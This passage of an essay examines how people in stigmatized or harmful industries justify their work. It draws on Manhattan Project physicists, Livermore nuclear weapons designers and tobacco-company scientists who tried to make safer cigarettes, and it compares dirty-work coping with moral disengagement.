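In *Positive Identity Construction*, Roberts and Creary (2011) connect Ashforth and Kreiner's tactics with the evaluative route, because reframing a job and discounting its critics both lead workers to value their group more. The other routes do not depend on changing anyone's opinion of the occupation.

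Only the virtue route is about moral qualities, and it concerns Marta's character more than her product. She can be honest with her colleagues, brave in meetings and steadily better at her job while building something she ought not to build. So a contented employee in a contested industry may never have needed an excuse, because her satisfaction may come from learning a difficult skill among people who respect her. Dutton and her co-authors argued that positive identities also strengthen people by helping them build good relationships at work. Dutton (2010) wrote in *The Power and Possibilities in Positive Work-Related Identities*, a summary of the research, that the research's implications still invited "further empirical confirmation".

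### Coping or disengagement?

Much of what dirty-work researchers record as coping would also count as moral disengagement. The table shows roughly how the two sets of terms match.

| What Marta might say | In dirty-work research | In research on moral disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| "My missiles protect the country." | Reframing | Moral justification |
| "We are not like the firms that sell to dictators." | Selective comparison | Advantageous comparison |
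| "What counts is how close it lands to the aiming point." | Recalibrating | Disregard of consequences |
| "The engineering is fascinating." | Refocusing | Disregard of consequences, if it keeps her from thinking about them |
| "The protesters know nothing about defence." | Discounting critics | Disparagement of critics |

The two traditions overlap partly because both use Sykes and Matza's work on delinquents, including the idea of condemning the condemners. But dirty-work researchers usually treat Marta's first sentence as a way to cope with other people's contempt, and judge it by its effect on her self-esteem. Bandura would have treated it as a way to do harm without feeling guilty.

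The contrast is less sharp in Ashforth's own work. He and Kreiner used an unflattering term, "defense mechanisms", for the tactics they described, and he later applied similar ideas to fraud. In *Business as usual*, Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004) asked why scandals such as Enron's involved so many caring parents and people who gave to charity. Part of their answer was that employees rationalized their corrupt acts. Ashforth and Anand also described how corruption becomes normal in a company as people make it routine, justify it and pass it on to newcomers. Newcomers to an honest but stigmatized trade could learn its beliefs in much the same way.

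Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, applied that corruption model to a company that was doing nothing illegal. VoiceTel, their pseudonym for a British call centre, answered the telephone for other businesses, and its receptionists hid that they were not in those businesses' offices. Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 66 people there, including 48 receptionists, 30 of whom discussed lying as part of the job. The receptionists recalled feeling uncomfortable about lying at first, but later they came to enjoy it and took pride in doing it well. They justified it as good customer service and said it hurt nobody.

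The VoiceTel receptionists fit both theories. Their initial discomfort suggests that they had a standard against lying and stopped applying it to these calls. Their close-knit workplace also gave them a flattering account of their skill. The interviews can't separate the two explanations, partly because the receptionists were looking back on how they had once felt. Jenkins and Delbridge did not design the study to examine lying, which came up only as the interviews went on, and they declined to take a position on whether it was wrong.

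To tell coping from disengagement, researchers would need to know what workers believed before they took the job. If Marta had always thought missile design was honourable, and began to say she was protecting the country only when friends criticized her, that justification would be a response to stigma. If she had once believed such work was wrong, and then changed her mind in a way that reduced her guilt about her own missiles but left her other moral judgments the same, that would be evidence of disengagement. Interviews before hiring and at intervals afterwards could show this better than a single survey.

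Researchers could also remind some arms engineers of public hostility to their industry and others of civilians killed by its products, then compare how strongly the two groups endorse the justification. If the reminder of hostility had the larger effect, the engineers would probably be defending their standing, while a larger effect from the reminder of deaths would suggest that they were defending themselves against guilt. Many people would presumably have both motives.

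Workers' conduct may help show whether they care about a worthy purpose or use it to avoid guilt. Those who use it to avoid guilt have a motive not to find out whether their work serves it, while those who care about it should want to know and be willing to make amends for harm. *Hero or Victim*, a dissertation from the University of Maryland, reports three studies of people whose jobs require them to do harm for a greater good. Those who saw themselves as heroes were more supportive of restitution for the people they harmed and of openness about their work. But when they perceived strong moral stigma, they shifted towards seeing themselves as victims, which worked against this support. Even deserved criticism may therefore make people in contested industries less open.

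Leaving may also be a sign of sincerity. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* also covers 77 union activists, 71 of whom saw their work as a calling. All eight interviewees who had left the union said they were dissatisfied with how well it served the movement's goals, so they evidently took those goals seriously enough to act on them. This would be good evidence in any industry, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the harm.

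### Does it matter whether the stigma is deserved?

The main objection to dirty-work research is that it does not judge whether a stigma is deserved. Ashforth and Kreiner report that many people in Bangladesh regard nurses as the moral equivalents of sex workers because they work night shifts and touch male strangers. A nurse who ignores these critics loses nothing, but a factory owner who employs young children and ignores his critics shuts out the people who could tell him what he is doing to the children. In the model, both are discounting outsiders' views.

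Researchers have good reason not to decide which jobs are respectable before interviewing anyone, because their judgments would reflect the prejudices of their time, like the old ones against actors and shopkeepers. Ashforth and Kreiner also foresaw that managing taint could have "dysfunctional consequences", so they did not assume that whatever raised self-esteem was good.

The 2007 findings can do harm when managers use them as advice. The digest by Management Resources recommends them as ways for managers to help their people "feel O.K. about" dirty work. For embalmers, this is kind and probably useful. But in a company whose product is killing its customers, an uneasy chemist may be the person most likely to say so, and a manager who talks the chemist out of that unease makes the company more dangerous.

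## How do nuclear weapons scientists and arms engineers justify their work?

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which American and British scientists built the first atomic bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran its main laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Many of the scientists had fled Europe or still had family there, and most joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

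People often asked Otto Frisch, who realized in 1940 that a bomb might be possible, why he had not dropped the idea. He answered that there was a war on and that some German scientists had probably had the same idea, according to *Week of the Bomb* (2019), a collection of quotations from histories of the project on the blog Word and Silence. Richard Feynman, then a graduate student, at first refused to take part. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalled going back to his thesis for about three minutes before he thought of Hitler with an atomic bomb and changed his mind.

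Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, took much longer to decide. He described his doubts in a 1989 interview (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). His professor in Poland found nothing wrong with his rough calculations but said that he would not do such work himself. Rotblat eventually justified the work by reasoning that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb if he had one. Germany's conquest of Poland in September 1939 convinced him to act on that reasoning.

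### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. At a dinner that March, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, Rotblat called this "a disagreeable shock", but he stayed. In the 1989 interview, he said he decided to leave in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who had corresponded with him, confirmed in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that he left because of this intelligence, not because of Groves's remark.

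He is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. Security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not learn from his example. He told people instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true. The officers had compiled a dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy, and they kept the ban even after admitting that the dossier was worthless.

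Most of the other scientists did not know what Rotblat knew. An American intelligence mission called Alsos found evidence in late 1944 that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, but the historian who interviewed Rotblat said that Los Alamos heard of this much later. In interviews reported in *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, both said they had thought Germany was the target until it surrendered in May 1945. It would be unfair to judge them by what Rotblat had heard the previous autumn. But after the surrender nobody could believe that the Allies needed the bomb against Hitler, and the scientists kept working for another ten weeks until the first test in July.

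The planners may never have shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. Makhijani found that in May 1943 a committee of senior officials favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less from a dud than the Germans would. Bethe was astonished to hear of this 52 years later. Makhijani called the evidence fragmentary, but it suggests that secrecy let the scientists keep believing in a purpose the planners did not share.

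Rotblat's memoir reports what his colleagues said about staying, in conversations before he left and long afterwards:

- The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

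He considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

This is one dissenter's summary of other people's motives, but independent accounts support the first two reasons. Paul Olum, another Los Alamos veteran, told the Oregon Daily Emerald (1982) that the bombing had seemed justified to him because an invasion of Japan might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Oppenheimer said at a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only once it has succeeded.

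In a 1982 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Robert Wilson, a division head who had been a pacifist before the war, described a meeting he had called in early 1945 to discuss why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer advised him not to hold the meeting, then attended and dominated it. He argued that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and that it would be bad if they designed the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret unless somebody demonstrated it. The twenty or so people present agreed to finish the bomb so that it could be demonstrated, a conclusion Wilson called a "rationalization".

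The argument had some merit. If the Americans could build a bomb, so could others, and a peace settlement that ignored this might not have lasted. But the group had found a new reason for the same work just as the old one was failing. The new reason lapsed too, because delegates signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first test, and the army kept the test secret. The argument also called for demonstrating the bomb, not destroying a city, and Wilson said he felt betrayed when the United States dropped it on Japan without a demonstration.

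Robert Wilson later could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated, but he remembered that leaving "simply was not in the air". Victor Weisskopf, who had come to Wilson's meeting, said that quitting "did not even cross my mind". According to *Richard Feynman's legacy* (Hodder Education Magazines), Feynman regretted that he had not stopped after the surrender to think about why he had joined. These men seem not to have needed an excuse, because they had a good reason to start and nothing made them check whether it still held. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), Rotblat attributed much of the continued work to inertia.

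Apart from Oppenheimer's remark, this testimony comes from memoirs and interviews decades later, when the scientists knew about Hiroshima and the arms race. Those who regret their work may underestimate how much they thought about it at the time. Some who stayed also protested. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, including Seaborg, submitted the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb against civilians.

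Scientists sincerely feared a German bomb, which explains why the work began but not why it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some then hoped to end the war with Japan, a reason many people outside physics shared. Others seem to have continued without a new reason.

### Life at a weapons laboratory

Nuclear weapons design became a permanent occupation after the war. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied it at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that he had been an anti-nuclear activist, but a Livermore scientist he debated at a high school impressed him so much that he moved to the town in 1987 to do research.

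In a public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, Gusterson said he had no security clearance and could enter little more than the laboratory's cafeteria. So he shared houses with three employees in turn, went to church with others, joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams, and recorded people's life stories. His first contact gave him five names, and those people gave him more, so his sample may leave out the people who least wanted to answer questions. But his 1996 book, *Nuclear Rites*, ends with comments on it by nine of the people he studied, according to a review of the book on Danny Reviews.

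More of the scientists he met were liberal than conservative, though he had expected right-wing Republicans, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. Between 70 and 75 percent were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers, and hardly mentioned politics. In the 1989 essay *At Peace With The Bomb*, DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who had become a public critic of the laboratory, added high pay and job security to the attractions, and admitted that it could be fun to design a hundred-kiloton device small enough to fit into a suitcase.

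When the scientists did justify their work, they appealed to deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack a rival that can destroy it in return. DeWitt's colleagues would say, "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used." Gusterson's interviewees told him they had no nightmares about nuclear war, and one was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

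Gusterson recalled in a 2008 interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that another weapons scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral. In this view, napalm is worse than a hydrogen bomb because armies use napalm. Most of the scientists also thought it would be unethical to do the same work in Iran or North Korea, which they considered too unstable to have nuclear weapons. Bandura would call the remark about napalm an advantageous comparison, and Ashforth and Kreiner would call the one about Iran a selective comparison.

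### Tests and secrecy

Gusterson thought nuclear tests did a lot to sustain the scientists' confidence. Until 1992, a designer whose idea won a place on the test schedule would work on it for months, sometimes eighty hours a week, before colleagues detonated the device under the Nevada desert. By the late 1980s, a test could cost $50 million. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), another anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, describes how newcomers learned the trade by taking part in this cycle of design and testing, and how each success showed that both the device and its designers were reliable.

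MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of Gusterson's book, quotes his description of nuclear tests as a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. He thought that people who repeatedly mastered a huge explosion came to feel that nuclear weapons in general were under control. A successful test is good evidence that a warhead will work, but not that frightened leaders will behave sensibly in a crisis, and deterrence depends on both.

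The review also retells three scientists' accounts of watching bombs explode above ground. One found the result impressive, another was stunned and had misgivings ever after, and the third wet his trousers in terror and eventually gave up weapons work. After testing moved underground, later generations of designers saw little more than needles flickering on instruments. Three accounts are weak evidence, but they fit Bandura's view that distance makes it easier to disregard what a weapon does.

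Secrecy kept the work out of ordinary conversation. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Security checks made scientists wary of attending peace meetings. Those who wanted to leave might be unable to show a new employer their work.

Yet some of what the scientists didn't know was public. Gusterson found in the late 1980s that most people at the laboratories didn't know the United States had promised, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate an end to the arms race. When one warhead designer told Gusterson he was wrong about this, Gusterson posted him a photocopy of the treaty. People who worked on these weapons to keep the peace had good reason to know what their country had agreed to do about them.

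### The language of strategy

Carol Cohn, an American academic, studied the strategists who plan how a country might use nuclear weapons. In 1984 she attended a workshop on the subject for college teachers, then stayed on at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) argues that the strategists' specialized language, which she called "technostrategic", helped them to think and act as they did. *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, also by Cohn, describes how learning this language could make a person's own thinking more abstract, until it focused on the survival of weapons rather than people. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Larkin, 2025) reconsiders what the 1987 paper offers in a new nuclear age.

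Gusterson heard similar language at the laboratories. Designers called the weapon a "device", never a bomb, and described the people it might burn as "carbonized". They also used many birth metaphors, which he suspected were a way of saying that their work was really about life. The scientists replied that people talk this way about any creative work.

That is a reasonable answer, and jargon alone is weak evidence of evasion. A planner comparing two arsenals needs technical terms, however he feels about the weapons. Cohn's point about what the language leaves out is harder to dismiss. If strategists have many terms for the survival of missiles but few for that of cities, some questions will be awkward to ask in a meeting.

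### Did anyone discuss the ethics?

Several people who knew the weapons laboratories well said that hardly anyone there tried to justify their work. Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and that they had never thought much about its morality. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, has published his view in extracts from Gusterson's book. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about the weapons laboratories in New Mexico, said that ethics was never a topic of conversation. DeWitt thought that nuclear war seemed too remote to the designers to trouble their consciences.

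All three were critics of the laboratories, and Gusterson's interviews suggest another explanation for the silence. Scientists repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues didn't. They can't all have been right about their colleagues. Some may have been trying to impress an anthropologist. But if many of them meant it, then many scientists at the laboratory had private views about the ethics of their work and believed they were alone in this. Gusterson blamed the laboratory for giving them nowhere to discuss it.

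Livermore's scientists differ from the work groups in Ashforth and Kreiner's model, whose members build up a justification by talking to one another. The scientists did share a justification, deterrence, but they seem to have had little practice defending it or finding its weak points.

### If deterrence works

The scientists could reply that their motives and vocabulary matter little if deterrence prevents war. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and would have kept them even if Livermore had closed. Soviet leaders were unlikely to attack if they were certain of retaliation, and American leaders were less likely to panic if they were certain they could retaliate. Neither side's leaders could judge a warhead themselves, and McNamara quotes a Los Alamos expert who wrote in 1987 that their belief in the weapons "rests solely on assurances given to those leaders by scientists".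 On this argument, an engineer who makes a warhead more reliable makes war less likely. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

If this argument is sound, the scientists slept well because they were right that nobody would use the weapons, not because they were evading anything. It would also mean that the engineer who designs napalm is responsible for more deaths than they are. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called their belief a form of denial, but that diagnosis makes sense only if the belief is false or they had no good grounds for it. Rotblat's example doesn't count against them either. He too had justified his work by deterrence, and he left when he learned that Germany had no bomb to deter, whereas Livermore's scientists in the 1980s faced a rival with an enormous arsenal.

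The deterrence argument is hard to prove because the decades since 1945 would look the same whether deterrence had worked or the world had been lucky. A single failure could also kill more people than deterrence had ever saved. Describing these weapons as "never to be used" is incomplete, because a threat deters only if the other side believes that someone would carry it out. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do.

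Even if deterrence works, it justifies only the weapons it requires. DeWitt thought that bureaucratic momentum, good jobs and prestige kept the arms race going after most participants had realized that the weapons had little military use. He pointed out that the laboratories had opposed the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests, and that their managers resisted any serious attempt to limit testing. This looks self-interested, but someone who sincerely believed in deterrence might also have opposed a test ban, for fear that untested weapons would become unreliable.

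The end of the Cold War weakened the scientists' justification, much as Germany's defeat had in 1945. In 1989 DeWitt wrote that if the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stayed on his course, people might see the laboratories as dinosaurs. The Soviet Union broke up two years later, and American testing stopped in 1992. The laboratories turned to computer simulations and giant lasers. Gusterson said in his talk that they had about as many weapons scientists as before and a larger research budget.

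The two cases differ in that Russia kept its nuclear weapons, while Germany had never had any. A scientist who stayed at Livermore in 1993 could still say there was an arsenal to deter. A few designers had changed their minds much earlier. Ted Taylor, who developed bombs at Los Alamos until 1956, came to support complete abolition after his thinking changed in the 1960s, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor’s Interview*.

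### Weapons that armies do use

Engineers who make conventional weapons can't say that nobody will use their weapons. Marta, the missile engineer, can appeal to deterrence to some extent, since a country with good missiles is a less tempting target. But she also has to defend what happens when her army fires her missiles, and her best argument is that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders.

People have made the same case for armed drones. The editors who introduced Caldicott's interview with Gusterson noted that some saw drones as a moral alternative to traditional warfare, but objected that American officials were counting every man of military age near a strike as a combatant. Marta's argument is much easier to test than deterrence, but the result depends on who decides which of the dead were civilians. An engineer who relies on the official figures may be relying on the army's definition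 of a civilian.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. If Marta worked on one, she could no longer say that officers choose the targets. Commanders would still decide when and where to use it, but she and her colleagues would have helped determine what it recognizes as a target. She might argue that software doesn't panic or take revenge, so it could spare civilians a frightened soldier would shoot. This may not be true of every weapon, so she would need evidence of how hers behaves in combat, including whom it has killed by mistake.

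## What happened to tobacco scientists who tried to make cigarettes safer?

From the 1950s, cigarette companies employed hundreds of scientists who worked on making cigarettes less deadly. Their work is probably the best-documented case of people trying to reduce an industry's harm from inside it, because lawsuits forced the companies to open their files. *What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) puts the archive at more than 14 million documents. It includes memos the scientists wrote at the time, whereas most of what is known about bomb designers' reasons comes from interviews and memoirs.

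### The filter problem

In the early 1950s, studies linking smoking to lung cancer alarmed the public, and tobacco companies turned to filters. Filter-tipped brands rose from 1.4 percent of American sales in 1952 to more than 40 percent by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration*, a 2023 study of industry documents. An ideal filter would trap tar, the toxic residue in smoke, and let nicotine and flavour through.

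Some of the products were dreadful, such as Kent cigarettes, which were advertised as offering "health protection" but had a filter that contained asbestos (Shapiro, 2025, *Dead ends*). But the research seems to have begun sincerely, since companies could have spent less if they had only wanted to reassure smokers. Harris, in *The intractable cigarette 'filter problem'*, found that American companies spent millions of dollars on filters in the 1950s and 1960s, which suggested to him that the designers were genuinely optimistic.

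Industry scientists' private statements fit this view. In 1958, scientists from British American Tobacco visited companies in the United States and Canada and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer. That year, a Philip Morris scientist urged his company to admit the danger. PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes* quotes his prediction that the company would then have a "wealth of ammunition" against competitors without a safer cigarette. He evidently thought the company could save lives and beat its competitors at the same time.

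The chemistry was harder than the scientists had hoped, because many of the substances that gave smoke its flavour belonged to the same chemical classes as those that caused cancer. In 1966, a Philip Morris executive wrote that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration".

Researchers still disagree about whether filters made cigarettes safer. Several studies since the 1960s have found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes. *Illusion of filtration* objects that these studies ignored other design changes, such as changes in the amount of tobacco in each cigarette. *The filter fraud persists* argues that nearly all independent research finds no benefit, and that industry scientists understood this in the 1960s.

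### Wakeham, Yeaman and the lawyers

Helmut Wakeham, a physical chemist from a Seventh-day Adventist family, had never smoked when he joined Philip Morris. He became its director of research in 1960. Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes* describes a November 1961 memo in which Wakeham reported that his laboratory had found at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. He proposed to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette, meaning one that doctors would concede posed minimal risk. He thought a cigarette with less nicotine and less irritating smoke would take two to five years to develop, and one with fewer carcinogens would take seven to ten.

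Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at the rival firm Brown & Williamson, made a bolder proposal in 1963, six months before the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking. He wanted the company to admit the health risks, work harder to reduce them, and then sell a cigarette with a "triple, or quadruple or quintuple filter" that still delivered plenty of nicotine.

Neither plan got far, Schwartz reports. The companies' lawyers feared that advertising a cigarette as safer because it had less tar would concede that tar was harmful, and that smokers of the company's older brands could then sue. Without the health claim, though, smokers had little reason to choose a safer cigarette over a tastier one. The research itself was also a risk, because the results might end up in court. Wakeham summed up the legal department's view as "you couldn't be criticized for not knowing something". The lawyers had reason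 to worry, since Wakeham's 1961 memo did eventually come out at a liability trial.

Wakeham blamed much of the resistance on Paul Smith, the company's general counsel, who he thought used the threat of lawsuits to gain power. This is only Wakeham's side of an old quarrel. Lawyers also did not all take the same side. Yeaman, who later became chief executive of Brown & Williamson, was a lawyer too.

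Wakeham could say almost anything inside Philip Morris, but this had little effect on what the company said publicly. Its president, Joseph Cullman, encouraged him to speak his mind and asked so many questions at Wakeham's monthly seminars that they often ran twice as long as planned. Yet in 1962 Cullman told shareholders that there was no clinical proof that smoking caused lung cancer.

Some of his colleagues at Philip Morris cited their own good character as evidence that cigarettes didn't harm the lungs. James Bowling, Cullman's assistant, told The New Yorker in 1963, "We believe there is no connection, or we wouldn't be in the business."

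### Working with the National Cancer Institute

From 1967 to 1980, the US National Cancer Institute ran its own programme to develop a "less hazardous cigarette", with help from universities and tobacco industry scientists, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts*. The institute invited the industry onto the planning committee because it assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer cigarettes. It also needed their knowledge of cigarette making and would depend on them to manufacture any new design. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* compares this programme with a similar effort on tooth decay, in which officials worked with the sugar industry.

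Public health groups eventually turned against the cigarette programme, saying that the companies had co-opted it. Some of the officials continued to believe in the goal. Gio Batta Gori, a former deputy director of the institute's division on the causes and prevention of cancer, argued in *Less Hazardous Smokes* that manufacturers could make progressively less hazardous cigarettes.

The institute's dilemma has come up repeatedly, because many of the people who know most about cigarettes work for tobacco companies. In 1996, Canada appointed three industry scientists to a ten-member committee on modifying cigarettes. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* says that such Canadian reports printed the industry members' minority opinions directly below the main conclusions, including challenges to widely accepted facts.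 When the US Institute of Medicine studied safer tobacco products a few years later, it kept industry scientists off the committee, but the industry still offered its expertise.

### Why low-tar cigarettes disappointed

The main result of this research was the low-tar cigarette. People who smoke more are more likely to get lung cancer, so it was reasonable to expect that less tar in each cigarette would mean fewer deaths. The US government measured tar and nicotine with a machine that puffed every cigarette the same way, and the new brands did well on this test.

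People smoke largely for nicotine and, unlike the testing machines, they draw harder on a weak cigarette to get it. Researchers call this compensation. Cigarette smoke contains roughly ten times as much tar as nicotine. Suppose a smoker usually gets 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of tar from a cigarette. She switches to a light brand that the machine rates at half a milligram of nicotine and 5 milligrams of tar. If she puffs harder until she gets her usual milligram of nicotine, she still takes in 10 milligrams of tar.

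Smokers who compensate fully for a weaker cigarette take in as much nicotine as before, so the ratio of tar to nicotine determines how much tar they inhale. William Farone, a Philip Morris chemist, thought designers could lower that ratio to about 3 milligrams of tar per milligram of nicotine.

The testing machine also left the ventilation holes in low-tar cigarettes open, while smokers often covered them with their fingers. *Protecting public health and the environment* reports that a Rotterdam court has confirmed that the standard test underestimates what smokers inhale. The Dutch call such a cigarette a *sjoemelsigaret*, or fraudulent cigarette.

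The health statistics were disappointing too. The Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on tobacco harm reduction cites a review in which smokers of low-tar cigarettes had a modestly lower risk of lung cancer than other smokers, but about the same risk of heart disease. Another analysis compared Americans studied from 1959 to 1965 with those studied from 1982 to 1988. Average tar had fallen substantially between the two periods, but the relative risk of lung cancer had not fallen among people who smoked the same number of cigarettes. Differences in how long or how heavily people had smoked when young may have affected the comparison. The Institute concluded that the cigarettes had not reduced disease in proportion to their tar ratings, partly because of compensation and partly because the smoke contained higher concentrations of some carcinogens.

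Cigarettes rated at 15 milligrams of tar or less rose from 2 percent of American consumption in 1967 to 82 percent in 1998. In 1977 a British American Tobacco document recommended advertising to make smokers "confident in maintaining" the habit. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge in the government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies, found that the companies had known for years that smokers of light cigarettes smoked more of them to get enough nicotine, as *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling* (Los Angeles Times) reports.

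A scientist who worked on lowering tar in 1965 could reasonably have expected to save lives. But a small improvement, or an apparent one, can do harm if people who would otherwise have quit keep smoking because of it. No one knows how many smokers did this, so low-tar cigarettes may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

### Farone's eight years

Farone knew nothing of Wakeham's and Yeaman's defeats when he joined Philip Morris in 1976. He did well at first, and after a year the company made him director of applied research, with a staff of 150. He tried cobalt filters to reduce carbon monoxide and bred bacteria to eat nitrosamines, the most dangerous carcinogens in smoke.

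Farone had much more trouble finding out whether his ideas worked. At Lever Brothers, where he had worked earlier, colleagues readily shared safety results and often presented them to the government. At Philip Morris, every biological test went through Thomas Osdene, who ran a separate research division and usually reported the results to Farone orally, weeks or months later. Once, Farone asked for a sheet of paper Osdene was reading from. Farone later testified that Osdene let him look but said he had to destroy the page because it was "not supposed to be here".

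Philip Morris ran most of the tests at a laboratory it owned in Europe. Osdene and others told Farone that the company did this to keep the work beyond the reach of American courts and regulators. It also left Farone, a senior chemist, without the data he needed to check a result or persuade a doubtful manager.

Farone gradually noticed that the company moved quickly on projects that saved money, such as a laser system for punching ventilation holes in cigarette paper, while projects that would have made smoking safer dragged on for years. The delay was usually because someone said that consumers would not accept the product. That may sometimes have been true, and a safer cigarette would not help if nobody smoked it. But the same managers judged both what consumers would accept and whether a project was a legal risk, so they could easily have cited consumers when their real concern was legal.

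The evidence is clearer for Victor DeNoble, a Philip Morris scientist who studied how addictive nicotine is. In 1983, lawyers for the company wrote that performing and publishing such research seemed "ill-advised from a litigation point of view". Shortly afterwards the company closed DeNoble's laboratory and forced him out. Word spread among the scientists that the company would stop any research that might hurt it in court.

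Farone still expected to continue. In December 1983, Max Hausermann, the vice president of research, told him he would soon take over Hausermann's job, in charge of all 600 scientists. Six months later, Hausermann told him that the company's management had changed and he would not get the job, and suggested that he hire a lawyer. Farone thought he had lost the promotion because his wife, who also worked for the company, had filed a sex discrimination complaint. He told the company he was prepared to file his own complaint, and within a week it fired him for "irreconcilable differences" and insubordination.

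His dismissal is weak evidence that Philip Morris punished people for working on safety, because by his own account he blamed the discrimination complaint at the time, and the company blamed his attitude. The lawyers' memo about DeNoble is much stronger evidence.

Farone started a chemical consulting firm and stayed out of the tobacco dispute for nine years. In December 1993, an investigator from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted to regulate cigarettes, called him unexpectedly. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with Philip Morris, but he agreed to explain how cigarettes work, using what he considered public knowledge. The FDA gave him the code name Philip. An official who led the inquiry said that everything Farone told them proved accurate, and that he admitted when he didn't know something.

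In April 1994, Farone watched on television as the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. He decided to fight them, and in 1995 he made a public statement for the FDA. He later testified in several lawsuits. *Day 125 William Anthony Farone* (2013), a blog post, covered his testimony at a trial in Montreal that year.

He never concluded that working on safer cigarettes had been wrong. He told the FDA how the companies controlled nicotine and why it was "a good thing to do". He may well have helped smokers more by teaching the FDA than by eight years of research, but he could teach it only because he had been an insider.

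### What other Philip Morris employees thought

Few Philip Morris employees had any say in how the company designed cigarettes. McDaniel and Malone looked at how the rest responded when the company began to present itself as responsible in the late 1990s, as it faced lawsuits and falling public esteem. They analysed 200 internal documents, most from 1999 to 2002.

In 1998, employees of the American tobacco business rated statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("absolutely"). Management regarded scores of 3.8 or more as a strength and 3.2 or less as a weakness.

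| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The company is socially responsible | 3.8 |
| The company is ethical | 3.7 |
| The company is honest | 3.4 |
| Senior management is trustworthy | 3.2 |
| Employees can believe what senior management tells them | 2.8 |
| Morale is good | 2.3 |

Employees of America's biggest cigarette maker thought it fairly ethical but did not much believe their bosses. They were answering their employer's survey, and the people who thought worst of the company had probably left or never joined. In earlier interviews and focus groups, which included staff from the parent company's food and beer businesses, employees said honesty and social responsibility were important but not especially typical of the company.

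The company also set up a department to prevent youth smoking, led by a former marketing executive. It offered employees $250 and a plaque for any idea it used, and they sent in between 180 and 240 ideas from 1999 to 2002. Three won awards: sponsoring a television documentary on raising resilient children, advertising a school curriculum in an education newspaper, and giving materials to religious organizations.

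The department apparently turned down all the rest, most of them as "currently out of scope". The rejected ideas included supporting a national minimum smoking age of 21 and temporarily barring shops that sold tobacco to children from selling it at all. One employee proposed that the company stop making cigarettes and close its plants. McDaniel and Malone, who favour phasing out tobacco, could not find out why the department rejected these ideas. Some deserved rejection, such as a plan to print the names of teenage smokers in the local newspaper. But all three winning ideas promoted advice or education, and none would have restricted sales.

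Other employees worried that the company might mean what it said, and some feared that preventing youth smoking would put it out of business. When a focus group saw an advertisement admitting that light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones, one member asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?"

### The industry's reply

The companies have a serious answer to the charge that they held back safer products. They say they tried to sell them, but smokers, health campaigners and the courts made this difficult.

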